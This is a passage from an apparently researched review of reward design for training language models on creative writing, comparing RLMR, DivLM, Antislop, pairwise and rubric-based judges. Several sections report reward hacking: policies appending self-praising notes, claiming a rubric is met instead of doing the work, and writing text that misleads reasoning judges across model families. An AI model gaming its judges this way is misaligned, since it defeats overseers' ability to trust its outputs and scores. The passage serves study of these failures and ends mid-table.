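Liao and colleagues tested each approach on Qwen2.5-32B. They measured writing with WritingBench and with WriteEval, their own set of 890 mostly everyday Chinese writing tasks. The WriteEval score is the percentage of tasks on which a judge, Claude 4 Opus, preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. Human experts had chosen each reference answer from the responses of six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

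| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Rules only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without filtering of groups | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

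The preprint gives the WritingBench score for quality-only training as 7.05 in its table but 6.35 in its text. The published AAAI version has 7.05 in both places, so 7.05 is probably correct.

Training on quality alone raised the writing scores and lowered both instruction-following scores. Training on rules alone gave the largest gain on ComplexBench but made the writing worse than before training. RLMR did better than fixed weights on all four tests. On three other models, it also did better in every comparison except ComplexBench on a small DeepSeek model.

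However, the dynamic penalty may not explain all of RLMR's lead over fixed weights. The row "without filtering" appears to be RLMR with the penalty but without dropping uninformative groups. On WritingBench, this version beats fixed weights by only 0.21 points, and the filter adds another 0.59. Liao and colleagues don't say whether the fixed-weight run used the filter. If it didn't, much of RLMR's lead in writing quality could come from better selection of training groups, which would probably help the other methods too. The evidence for the penalty is stronger on instruction following, where RLMR beats fixed weights by 3 to 4 percentage points even without the filter.

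Human evaluators compared the models on 200 WriteEval tasks. They preferred RLMR to the quality-only model in 45.5% of comparisons and to the fixed-weight model in 33.5%. Many of the rest may have been ties, but the text doesn't report how many RLMR lost, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

The abstract instead gives a human win rate of 72.75% without explanation. Counting every remaining comparison as half a win raises 45.5% to 72.75%, but that would be justified only if the quality-only model never won. The 45.5% and 33.5% figures are safer to use.

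### Does RLMR prevent reward hacking?

Liao and colleagues report that the quality-only policy reached the highest scores from the writing reward model during training, but its IFEval score fell below the starting model's and its responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. RLMR raised the writing reward steadily while maintaining the IFEval score and producing shorter responses than the quality-only policy.

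This is good evidence that RLMR limits excessive length and disregard for instructions, but weaker evidence about reward hacking in general. IFEval tests verifiable instructions such as word counts and keywords, so a lower score doesn't show that the prose got worse. The quality-only policy scored higher than the starting model on both writing tests. These gains might be misleading, since language models judged both tests and may favour longer texts. But Liao and colleagues didn't track either test during training, so they can't show that writing quality fell while the reward rose.

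RLMR also leaves the writing reward unchanged for texts that pass the check. If two stories follow the prompt and one scores higher because of a stock twist, it still scores higher under RLMR. A prompt such as "write a story about a lighthouse" may give the checker nothing to test, in which case training optimises only the score from the writing reward model. Liao and colleagues don't report measurements of repeated phrases, stock plots or variety across stories, so their results don't show whether RLMR reduces those exploits.

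### Rewarding variety among stories

Like the reward models they supplement, these rules assess one text at a time. Developers could instead compare the stories in a group and give more reward to the unusual ones. They may need to do this even before they introduce a writing reward. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites several findings that training a base model to be an assistant already makes its outputs less varied.

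*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) builds such a reward for a method called DivLM. For each prompt, the policy writes ten stories. A judge labels each story with one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones, and lists its named characters and places. In a check on part of the data, the judge agreed with human labels 90% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another.

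A story earns more when its label is not overused within the group. With ten stories and three tones, the most even split is 4, 3 and 3. If a tone appears $\xi$ times, each story with that tone gets

$$S = 1 - \frac{\min(|\xi-3|,\,|\xi-4|)}{6}$$

with a small correction, omitted here, when too many tones have the same count. Suppose nine stories are sombre and one is humorous. Each sombre story gets 0.17 and the humorous one gets 0.67. Other things being equal, the humorous story has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. An ordinary reward model that liked sombre stories would do the opposite.

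If all ten stories are sombre, however, they all get zero and the reward doesn't move the policy towards other tones. The reward can make an uncommon tone more common, but it can't act on one that the policy never produces. This may be why DivLM starts with additional pretraining on 18 million tokens of fiction. That stage made the model's stories more varied but cut the share that were complete from 73% to 11%. Reinforcement learning then raised that share to 98.5%.

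For names, the reward depends on how many of the other nine stories use the same ones:

$$R_{\mathrm{names}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\nu \in Q}\frac{g(\nu)-1}{9}\right)^{5}$$

where $Q$ is the set of names in a story and $g(\nu)$ is the number of stories in the group that contain the name $\nu$. If a story has four names, one of which appears in all ten stories and the others nowhere else, it gets $0.75^5 = 0.24$.

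The policy could exploit this formula by adding sixteen irrelevant names that no other story uses. The shared name would then be one of twenty, and the reward would rise to $0.95^5 = 0.77$. To prevent this, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cap the number of names in the denominator at the number the original model typically uses. If that number were four, adding names would leave the reward at 0.24. A story without any names gets the average reward of the other stories, so leaving names out doesn't help either.

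They also withhold the variety reward from low-quality stories. To earn it, a story must pass at least two of three checks, which test whether it follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary about the writing task. Seriously malformed or incoherent texts get −1. This threshold stops a policy from earning credit for varied nonsense, but none of the checks measures how well a story is written.

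Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared DivLM with two earlier methods that measure variety by the distance between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The first is Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), from 2026. Chung and colleagues introduced the second, Diversified Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), in 2025. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model. All the models in the table derive from Llama-3.1-8B. The automated scores run from 0 to 1 and the human ratings from 1 to 5.

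| Model | Quality checks | Variety reward | Embedding distance | Human rating: quality | Human rating: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.125 | – | – |
| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.135 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.236 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.226 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| DivLM trained on embedding distance | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.230 | – | – |

The rise in the variety reward, from an average of about two genres in ten stories to between three and four, is weak evidence by itself because DivLM trained on that reward. The human ratings are more convincing. Three evaluators read sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts and found DivLM's sets clearly more varied than those of the other two methods, at about the same quality as DQO's. They didn't rate the starting model, so their ratings don't show how much DivLM improved on it or whether training made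 the prose worse.

Only 1.7% of DDPO's stories were complete, a rate so low that the rerun may not represent the method fairly. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained it on their own data, and other settings might have worked better.

The last row of the table shows how a policy can exploit a measure of variety. When the researchers replaced their reward with embedding distance, the stories' embeddings moved slightly further apart, but the scores for variety of tone and style fell well below those of the model after its fiction pretraining. The policy had learned to make the embeddings differ without varying tone or style.

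DivLM's labels could have a similar weakness. A policy could write a romance, a mystery and a fantasy that all end with the same twist, and the genre reward would count them as varied. Uniform targets may also be a poor fit for some prompts. If a user asks for a story about a child's funeral, the tone reward still favours about three humorous stories in every ten. The prompt-following check may not catch this, because a humorous story can still be about a funeral.

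In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) try to restore variety without a reward. They use instruction tuning, or training on example responses, to teach a model to switch into passages that resemble the freer output of a base model. Human annotators rated the tuned model's texts as more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained model in 70.3% of cases. Such a model could be a better starting point for training with a variety reward, because that training needs some variety in the model's outputs to begin with.

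### Suppressing overused phrases

Variety rewards compare a handful of stories for one prompt, but some habits show up only across thousands of texts. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) look for these habits by generating 2,000 stories with a model and comparing how often words and phrases appear in them and in human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as frequent in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human writing. With common function words removed, the sequence "heart hammered ribs" was nearly 1,200 times as frequent. A comparison like this would easily have caught "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' run.

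Antislop uses a sampler to suppress listed phrases while the model writes, instead of using these counts as a reward. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. It can leave a phrase in place when there is no good alternative, such as the word "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. At a moderate setting, it suppressed 90% of listed phrases in ordinary stories but still allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

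The sampler is slow because it may have to go back hundreds of times in one text. It cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 listed patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also offer a training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before an overused phrase, such as the name "Elara", and supplies plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" or "Freya". FTPO makes the alternatives more likely than the overused token, stops once they lead by a set margin, and penalises changes to the model's predictions for other tokens.

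The researchers compared FTPO with ordinary Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on the same examples. The results below are for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 graded writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded stories of about 30,000 tokens to produce the long-form score.

| Training | Listed patterns | Suppressed | Writing quality | Long-form score | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
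| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the listed phrases than DPO and did much less damage. It sometimes lowered quality slightly, with the long-form score falling by 3.8 points with the shortest list and 1.9 with the middle one. The safeguards were essential to preserving quality. In a separate test without the margin that stops training, suppression rose to 98% but writing quality collapsed to 19.6. With a stronger restraint on how far the affected tokens could move, quality reached 69.7 but only 56% of the listed phrases disappeared. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, Paech and colleagues had to restrict training to the model's final layer to avoid degradation,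 and suppression reached only 66%.

Language models supplied all the quality scores, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the test. The suppression rate covers only phrases on the list, so it can't show whether a new favourite name has replaced "Elara". The vocabulary scores suggest that FTPO didn't narrow the model's vocabulary overall, but they are too coarse to settle the question. A developer could build a new list from the trained model's stories and repeat the process.

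A developer could also penalize the listed phrases in the reward, but this might encourage the same evasion as LongWriter-Zero's repetition penalty. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which models got around banned words with small spelling changes or closely related forms. A list of phrases is even less useful against repeated plots, because two stories can share a twist without sharing any distinctive phrases.

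## Text written to persuade the judge

A policy can also raise its score by adding comments about the story, such as a closing note on how well it fulfils the request. Unlike a stock twist or an overused phrase, this note isn't part of the story. Someone who asked for a ghost story has no use for it, but the judge scores the whole response and may give credit for the note.

### Explanations appended to the text

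Jia and colleagues describe policies that append long explanations of how a text meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't. Other policies append praise for their own work. The researchers measured these additions on an internal set of creative-writing prompts.

| Model | Average response length | Average explanation length | Explanation as share of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, trained on scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
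| Base, trained with pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

Their table doesn't give a unit for length, which could be in characters or tokens. The shares are correct only if the explanations count towards the length of the response. If they do, the first policy's responses are 580 units longer than Writing-Zero's, 359 of which are explanations, and the remaining text is only 18% longer than Writing-Zero's.

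The table doesn't show how much of the commentary came from the scalar reward model. Jia and colleagues give no figures for the base model before training, and the two trained policies also differ in their training algorithm. The first policy lapsed into gibberish, which may have distorted its averages. Explanations already took up a tenth of the fine-tuned model's responses before any reward was applied, so some of the commentary can come from example texts.

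They also did not test why a reward model would give higher scores to responses with these notes. A note that restates the prompt's requirements may make a response look more relevant, and people who compare two texts quickly may believe the note without checking the story. Developers could cut the notes before scoring, but they would need a reliable way to find where the story ends.

### Claims in place of content

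A policy can go further and make claims instead of doing the work. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL*, where they trained small models to answer science questions and Qwen3-32B judged each answer against a rubric. They compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning. In one, the policy imitated finished answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric. In the other, their own method, the policy wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's predictions for each next token.

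The researchers searched the answers the model wrote after 600 steps of reinforcement learning for references to the rubric and for claims that the answer was correct, well structured or a suitable length. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone.

| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
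| Imitating finished answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Learning from token predictions | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The first policy lost 0.43 points overall, or 0.57 points per flagged answer, on a scale with a maximum of 1. One of its answers to a physics problem mostly described the required derivation and stated that the rubric was satisfied. The judge gave that answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer from the other policy that set out the equations.

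This run may be an unusually bad case. In the researchers' final comparison on the same kind of questions, models prepared by imitation still scored 0.68 or 0.82, depending on their size, even though a different judge had to quote supporting text before giving credit for content.

Requiring a quotation would probably help less with fiction. A judge can check whether an answer contains an equation, but if a note claims that a story has "layered characters", almost any scene could serve as evidence.

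### Outputs that mislead several judges

The stricter instruction worked on answers from a policy that had never trained against it. A policy that does train against such an instruction may find a way around it, as happened in a study of judges that reason before they score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It gave scores from 0 to 9 to responses to a wide range of prompts, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained further with GRPO.

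Liu and colleagues then used these judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly all the policies eventually scored close to 9 with their own judges. The reference judge scored the same policies on 1,000 prompts they hadn't trained on.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores late in training |
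|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught by reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught by reference judge | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100 (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), barely predicts how the policies trained with it turn out. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, so a developer choosing by accuracy on a fixed test set would have picked it, but its policies hacked it. The 4B judge that had learned the reference judge's reasoning had lower agreement, and its policies scored well.

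Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the hacking and raised the peak before the decline. A KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14B judge.

Instead of doing what the user asked, the Llama policy learned to write text that misled the reasoning judge about the task and about the quality of its response. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its outputs and found this strategy throughout. Before they read the outputs, the reasoning judges had looked like a solution, as the policies had improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly.

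The judges' instructions already required them to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers then rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The outputs also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used for HARPO. Its creative-writing part has 250 prompts, and GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The adjusted scores correct for style features such as length and formatting. Liu and colleagues also trained a second Llama policy using an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses.

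| Model | Adjusted score | Unadjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (baseline) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 31.8 |

The comparison models date from 2025 or earlier, but the two Llama policies still rank much higher than their size would suggest. They have 8 billion parameters, and a tuned Llama model with 70 billion scored 36.4. On unadjusted scores, the pairwise-trained policy beat the baseline almost every time. WritingBench gave an inflated score to the gibberish that Jia and colleagues reported, so this is at least the second writing benchmark on which a hacked policy has ranked near the top.

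The strategy worked better in some settings than in others. The two Qwen policies didn't reach this level on Arena-Hard-V2, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. On the benchmark's technical prompts, the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge scored 39.1, while the pairwise-trained one scored 86.2. The judge has to write its own answer to those prompts before it compares the other two, but the pairwise-trained policy evidently still misled it.

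Outputs that fooled a reasoning judge also fooled the model that taught it to reason, which isn't surprising. The transfer to GPT-4.1 is more worrying because that model had no part in the training. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that text that persuades one judge can also persuade a judge from another model family. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma-3-12B policy trained on its own judgements of its solutions to school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the share of solutions that the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share with the right answer stayed near 24%. In two of those runs, the researchers also showed the solutions to a Qwen3-4B judge. The share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from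 35% to 62% in one run and 64% in the other. A judge that first solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution was hardly ever fooled, but a judge can't do this for a story, which has no correct answer to work out in advance.

### When the judge credits criteria that a text doesn't meet

A rubric should make a judge harder to persuade, because the judge has to check specific points instead of forming an overall impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested how far this holds in medicine and science, but not in fiction, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rubric-based training can fail because the judge credits criteria that the text doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

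To study the first failure, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each prompt had its own rubric. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

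Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject, weighted by each criterion's importance:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t} J_{k,t}}{\sum_k w_k N_{k,t}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_{k,t}$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits it at step $t$, and $J_{k,t}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

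| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were therefore false credit. Larger policies did no better. In medicine, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points for each of the policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

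The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at deceiving the judge. If the judge's verdict on a criterion changes back and forth, that criterion can count as newly credited several times. Once real improvement slows, such errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But scores on HealthBench, an external test, also suggest that the policy got worse. Under the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, compared with a final score of 0.316 under the strong judge.

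Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. The examples in the table are invented to show what each type might look like in a story.

| Type of error | Share | Possible example in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0% | The rubric asks for a change of heart and a reason for it, and the story has only the change |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | The rubric asks for signs of the brother's guilt, and the judge assumes that he must feel guilty |
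| The text is merely on a related topic | 29.4% | The rubric asks for the sea to become a threat, and the story is set on a beach |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but they fell into each category in almost the same proportions. Language models also sorted the errors, so the categories are less certain than the exact percentages suggest.

The second type would be difficult to penalise in fiction. A medical answer should state the warning its rubric requires, but a good story often leaves readers to infer a character's guilt. A judge that credits only explicit statements would train a policy to make the character state it outright. A judge that also accepts inferences has to distinguish what the text hints at from its own guesses.

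Consulting three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's own prompt, let it write ten answers to each question $x$, and measure how much less probable those answers are without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right], \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)$$

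The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric in its prompt as it would with it. Its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

### When the rubric leaves things out

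The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing late in training, and the panel's rubric scores were still high. But when the same three panel models compared answers without the rubric, they mostly preferred those the model gave before training.

The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Majority votes on the 432 prompts without a tie give similar figures, 86% and 82%. The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

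| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The run meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking by these overall ratings, since the policy ended up worse than it started. But even the medical run with the weak judge doesn't meet it by the panel's rubric scores, because the policy's score rose from 0.25 to 0.36. Whether a run counts as reward hacking can therefore depend on which measure is used for true quality.

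Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carry only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but they cannot list every way it might be bloated or subtly wrong.

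This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers ran each configuration only once and didn't train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. For the comparison without the rubric, they also told the panel to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it probably increased the preference for the starting model. On HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight rewards presence, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller decline fits the explanation, but the prompts also differed.

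Two later projects try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at every training step, so that a policy can't rely on one template that satisfies them all, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead aims to repair a rubric's defects before training.

Adding more faults to the rubric can also create a new problem by giving the policy an incentive to write less. In POLARIS, the rubric for stories can deduct up to 151 points for faults and award only 100 for merits, so every extra scene risks losing points for another fault. The medical rubrics had roughly the opposite emphasis, which encouraged longer answers because every extra fact might satisfy another criterion.

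## Pairwise, rubric-based and reference-based judges

Changing the scorer changes which exploits earn reward. A scalar reward model can give one odd text an enormous score, while a judge that only picks the better of two texts doesn't measure how much better it is. A rubric can penalize specific faults, but not ones its writers left out. Human-written stories give a policy a target, though a scorer still has to judge how good those stories are. Most projects change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

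### How Writing-Zero's judge reaches a verdict

Jia and colleagues built their pairwise judge from Qwen3-32B-Base, the same model that became Writing-Zero. The judge receives a prompt and two texts, then works through five steps:

1. It classifies the request, for example as creative writing or a factual question.
2. It writes principles for judging that particular request, each with a scale from 1 to 10.
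3. It writes a critique that compares the texts on these principles and on four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness.
4. It gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%.
5. It gives each text a final score of up to 10.

None of the general criteria concerns literary quality, so the judge has to cover it in the principles it writes itself. The relevance scale deducts marks for unnecessary information, which may be one reason Writing-Zero added much shorter explanations to its texts than the policy trained on the scalar reward model.

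The exploit shrank but didn't disappear. Jia and colleagues print three responses by Writing-R1, the version that started from their fine-tuned model, and two of them still include notes explaining the writing. One is a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, followed by five points on the card's design. The third, a message to a heartbroken friend, has no such note, though the scalar-trained policy's version does.

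The judge learned from human preferences in two stages. First, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote principles and critiques for 1,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers trained the judge on the 500 examples in which Claude's verdict matched the human choice in both orders of presentation. Then reinforcement learning gave the judge +1 for picking the text that people had preferred and −1 for picking the other. When the judge was right but its two scores were less than 2 points apart, the reward shrank in proportion, so scores of 7 and 6.5 earned only 0.25. This encourages clear verdicts, but it could teach the judge to exaggerate small differences.

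Data selection could have carried a scalar reward model's biases into the new judge. Jia and colleagues had about 30,000 pairs of writing and used the scalar model to select 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and led by a wide margin. If that model favoured long texts, the longer text would win more often in the selected pairs than in the full set. They don't report checking for this.

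### Position bias

A judge that compares two texts may favour whichever comes first or second, regardless of quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. A new judge trained on Claude's filtered examples favoured the second text instead.

Jia and colleagues showed the judge every training pair in both orders, which removed any benefit from always choosing one position. During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the first text moved towards 50% on average, but it still varied between batches. To reduce this variation, they weighted correct verdicts according to the balance in each batch. If the judge prefers the first text in 60 of 100 pairs, a correct verdict for the first text gets a weight of $40/50 = 0.8$, and a correct verdict for the second gets $60/50 = 1.2$. This weighting visibly reduced the variation.

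A policy can't exploit position bias, because it doesn't choose where its text appears, but the bias can still distort training. If a judge favours the first text 60% of the time and the reference always comes second, 16 texts as good as the reference will average a reward of $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Ordinary GRPO would remove this offset by subtracting the group's average reward, but Writing-Zero's algorithm doesn't. Running every comparison in both orders would solve the problem but require twice as many comparisons.

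### From verdicts to rewards

Writing-Zero's algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), compares every text in a group with a reference text chosen at random from that group. A text scores +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses or ties, and BRPO uses these scores directly as the advantages.

Using a new reference at every step raises the standard as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues considered keeping a good text from an earlier step as the reference, but the policy would soon produce better texts than that one.

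BRPO limits how much a single strange text can affect training. Suppose a scalar reward model gives one of 16 texts a score of 10 and the others 0. Standard GRPO then gives the first text an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others −0.26. BRPO caps every advantage at +1, and the judge still separates the other 15 texts by quality. This would help against an exploit that depends on a few wildly overrated texts.

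But BRPO also gives the full reward for a very small lead. If two stories are equally good and a stock twist decides the verdict, the story with the twist gets the same +1 as a story that is far better than the reference. A weak but consistent bias in the judge can therefore have a large effect on training.

The choice of reference adds another problem. An exceptionally good reference beats nearly every other text, and an exceptionally bad one loses to nearly all of them, so the verdicts say little about the differences within the group. BRPO drops a group of $G$ texts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ if

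$$\frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

For a group of 16, the cutoff lies between 12 and 13 wins.

| Wins | Losses | Sum of rewards | Absolute sum divided by 16 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | +10 | 0.625 | Dropped |
| 12 | 4 | +8 | 0.5 | Kept |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| 4 | 12 | −8 | 0.5 | Kept |
| 3 | 13 | −10 | 0.625 | Dropped |

This filter is stricter than it looks. If the judge ranked all 16 texts consistently, the filter would drop a group whenever the reference was one of the four best or three worst texts, which is 7 times out of 16. In the remaining groups, the four best texts would always beat the reference and the three worst would always lose to it. A real judge is less consistent, so its results would be more mixed and the filter would probably drop fewer groups.

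Jia and colleagues also hope that the filter will stop the policy from copying superficial patterns in an unusual reference, but it does so only in some cases. Suppose the judge always prefers a story with a self-praising note, and two of the 16 stories have one. If the reference is one of those two, the 14 stories without a note all lose and the filter drops the group. If the reference has no note, both stories with one win, and the group usually stays because the others win or lose on quality. The note then becomes more common, so the filter can only slow this exploit.

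### A less accurate judge that trained a better policy

On 1,036 pairs of creative and cultural writing, the pairwise judge agreed with the human preference 57.5% of the time, while the scalar reward model agreed 64.7% of the time. On 831 pairs of everyday writing, such as text messages and social media posts, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. A majority vote over eight verdicts raised the judge's accuracy only to 59.2% and 57.6%, respectively. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 pairs, twenty times as many as the judge. The researchers also had to stop training the judge early because by then they were discarding over 95% of prompts as too easy or too hard to learn from.

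Even so, training with the pairwise judge produced the better policies on the in-house test. In human comparisons on 166 items, counting each tie as half a win, Writing-R1 won 60% against the fine-tuned model it started from and 53% against the scalar-trained version. The advantage over the scalar-trained version is small and could be due to chance.

If the advantage is real, accuracy on old texts may be the wrong measure. A scalar model that is right more often but consistently overrates long explanations can do more damage than a judge whose errors are mostly random. The judge also reads both texts side by side and must write down its reasons, which may make padding easier to notice.

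But the algorithm could equally explain the result. Jia and colleagues used the pairwise judge with BRPO and the scalar model with GRPO, so they changed the scorer and the algorithm together. BRPO's cap on large advantages alone might have prevented the scalar-trained policy's slide into gibberish. A fairly simple experiment could test this by using the scalar model with BRPO, giving each text +1 if its score exceeds that of a random reference and −1 otherwise.

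### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the judge's effect. In their task, a model continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next events. Their judge compares two continuations on aspects such as coherence, originality and consistency of character, and picks one.

The judge learned in two stages, like Writing-Zero's. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote analyses of more than 4,000 pairs that screenwriters had labelled, and the researchers kept only the roughly 1,400 in which Gemini agreed with the screenwriter whichever order the pair was shown in. Reinforcement learning then used the remaining human labels, together with new pairs on which several language models agreed in both orders. These model-generated labels are cheap and free of obvious position bias, but they teach the judge any other preference that those models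 share. If the models all favour tidy, uplifting endings, requiring agreement will not remove that bias.

The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A scalar reward model of the same size agreed with them 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Jia and colleagues found the reverse, so neither kind of scorer is always more accurate.

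Li and colleagues also compared each rollout with a random member of its group to train the 72-billion-parameter story model. Human evaluators then judged the stories the model wrote for 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
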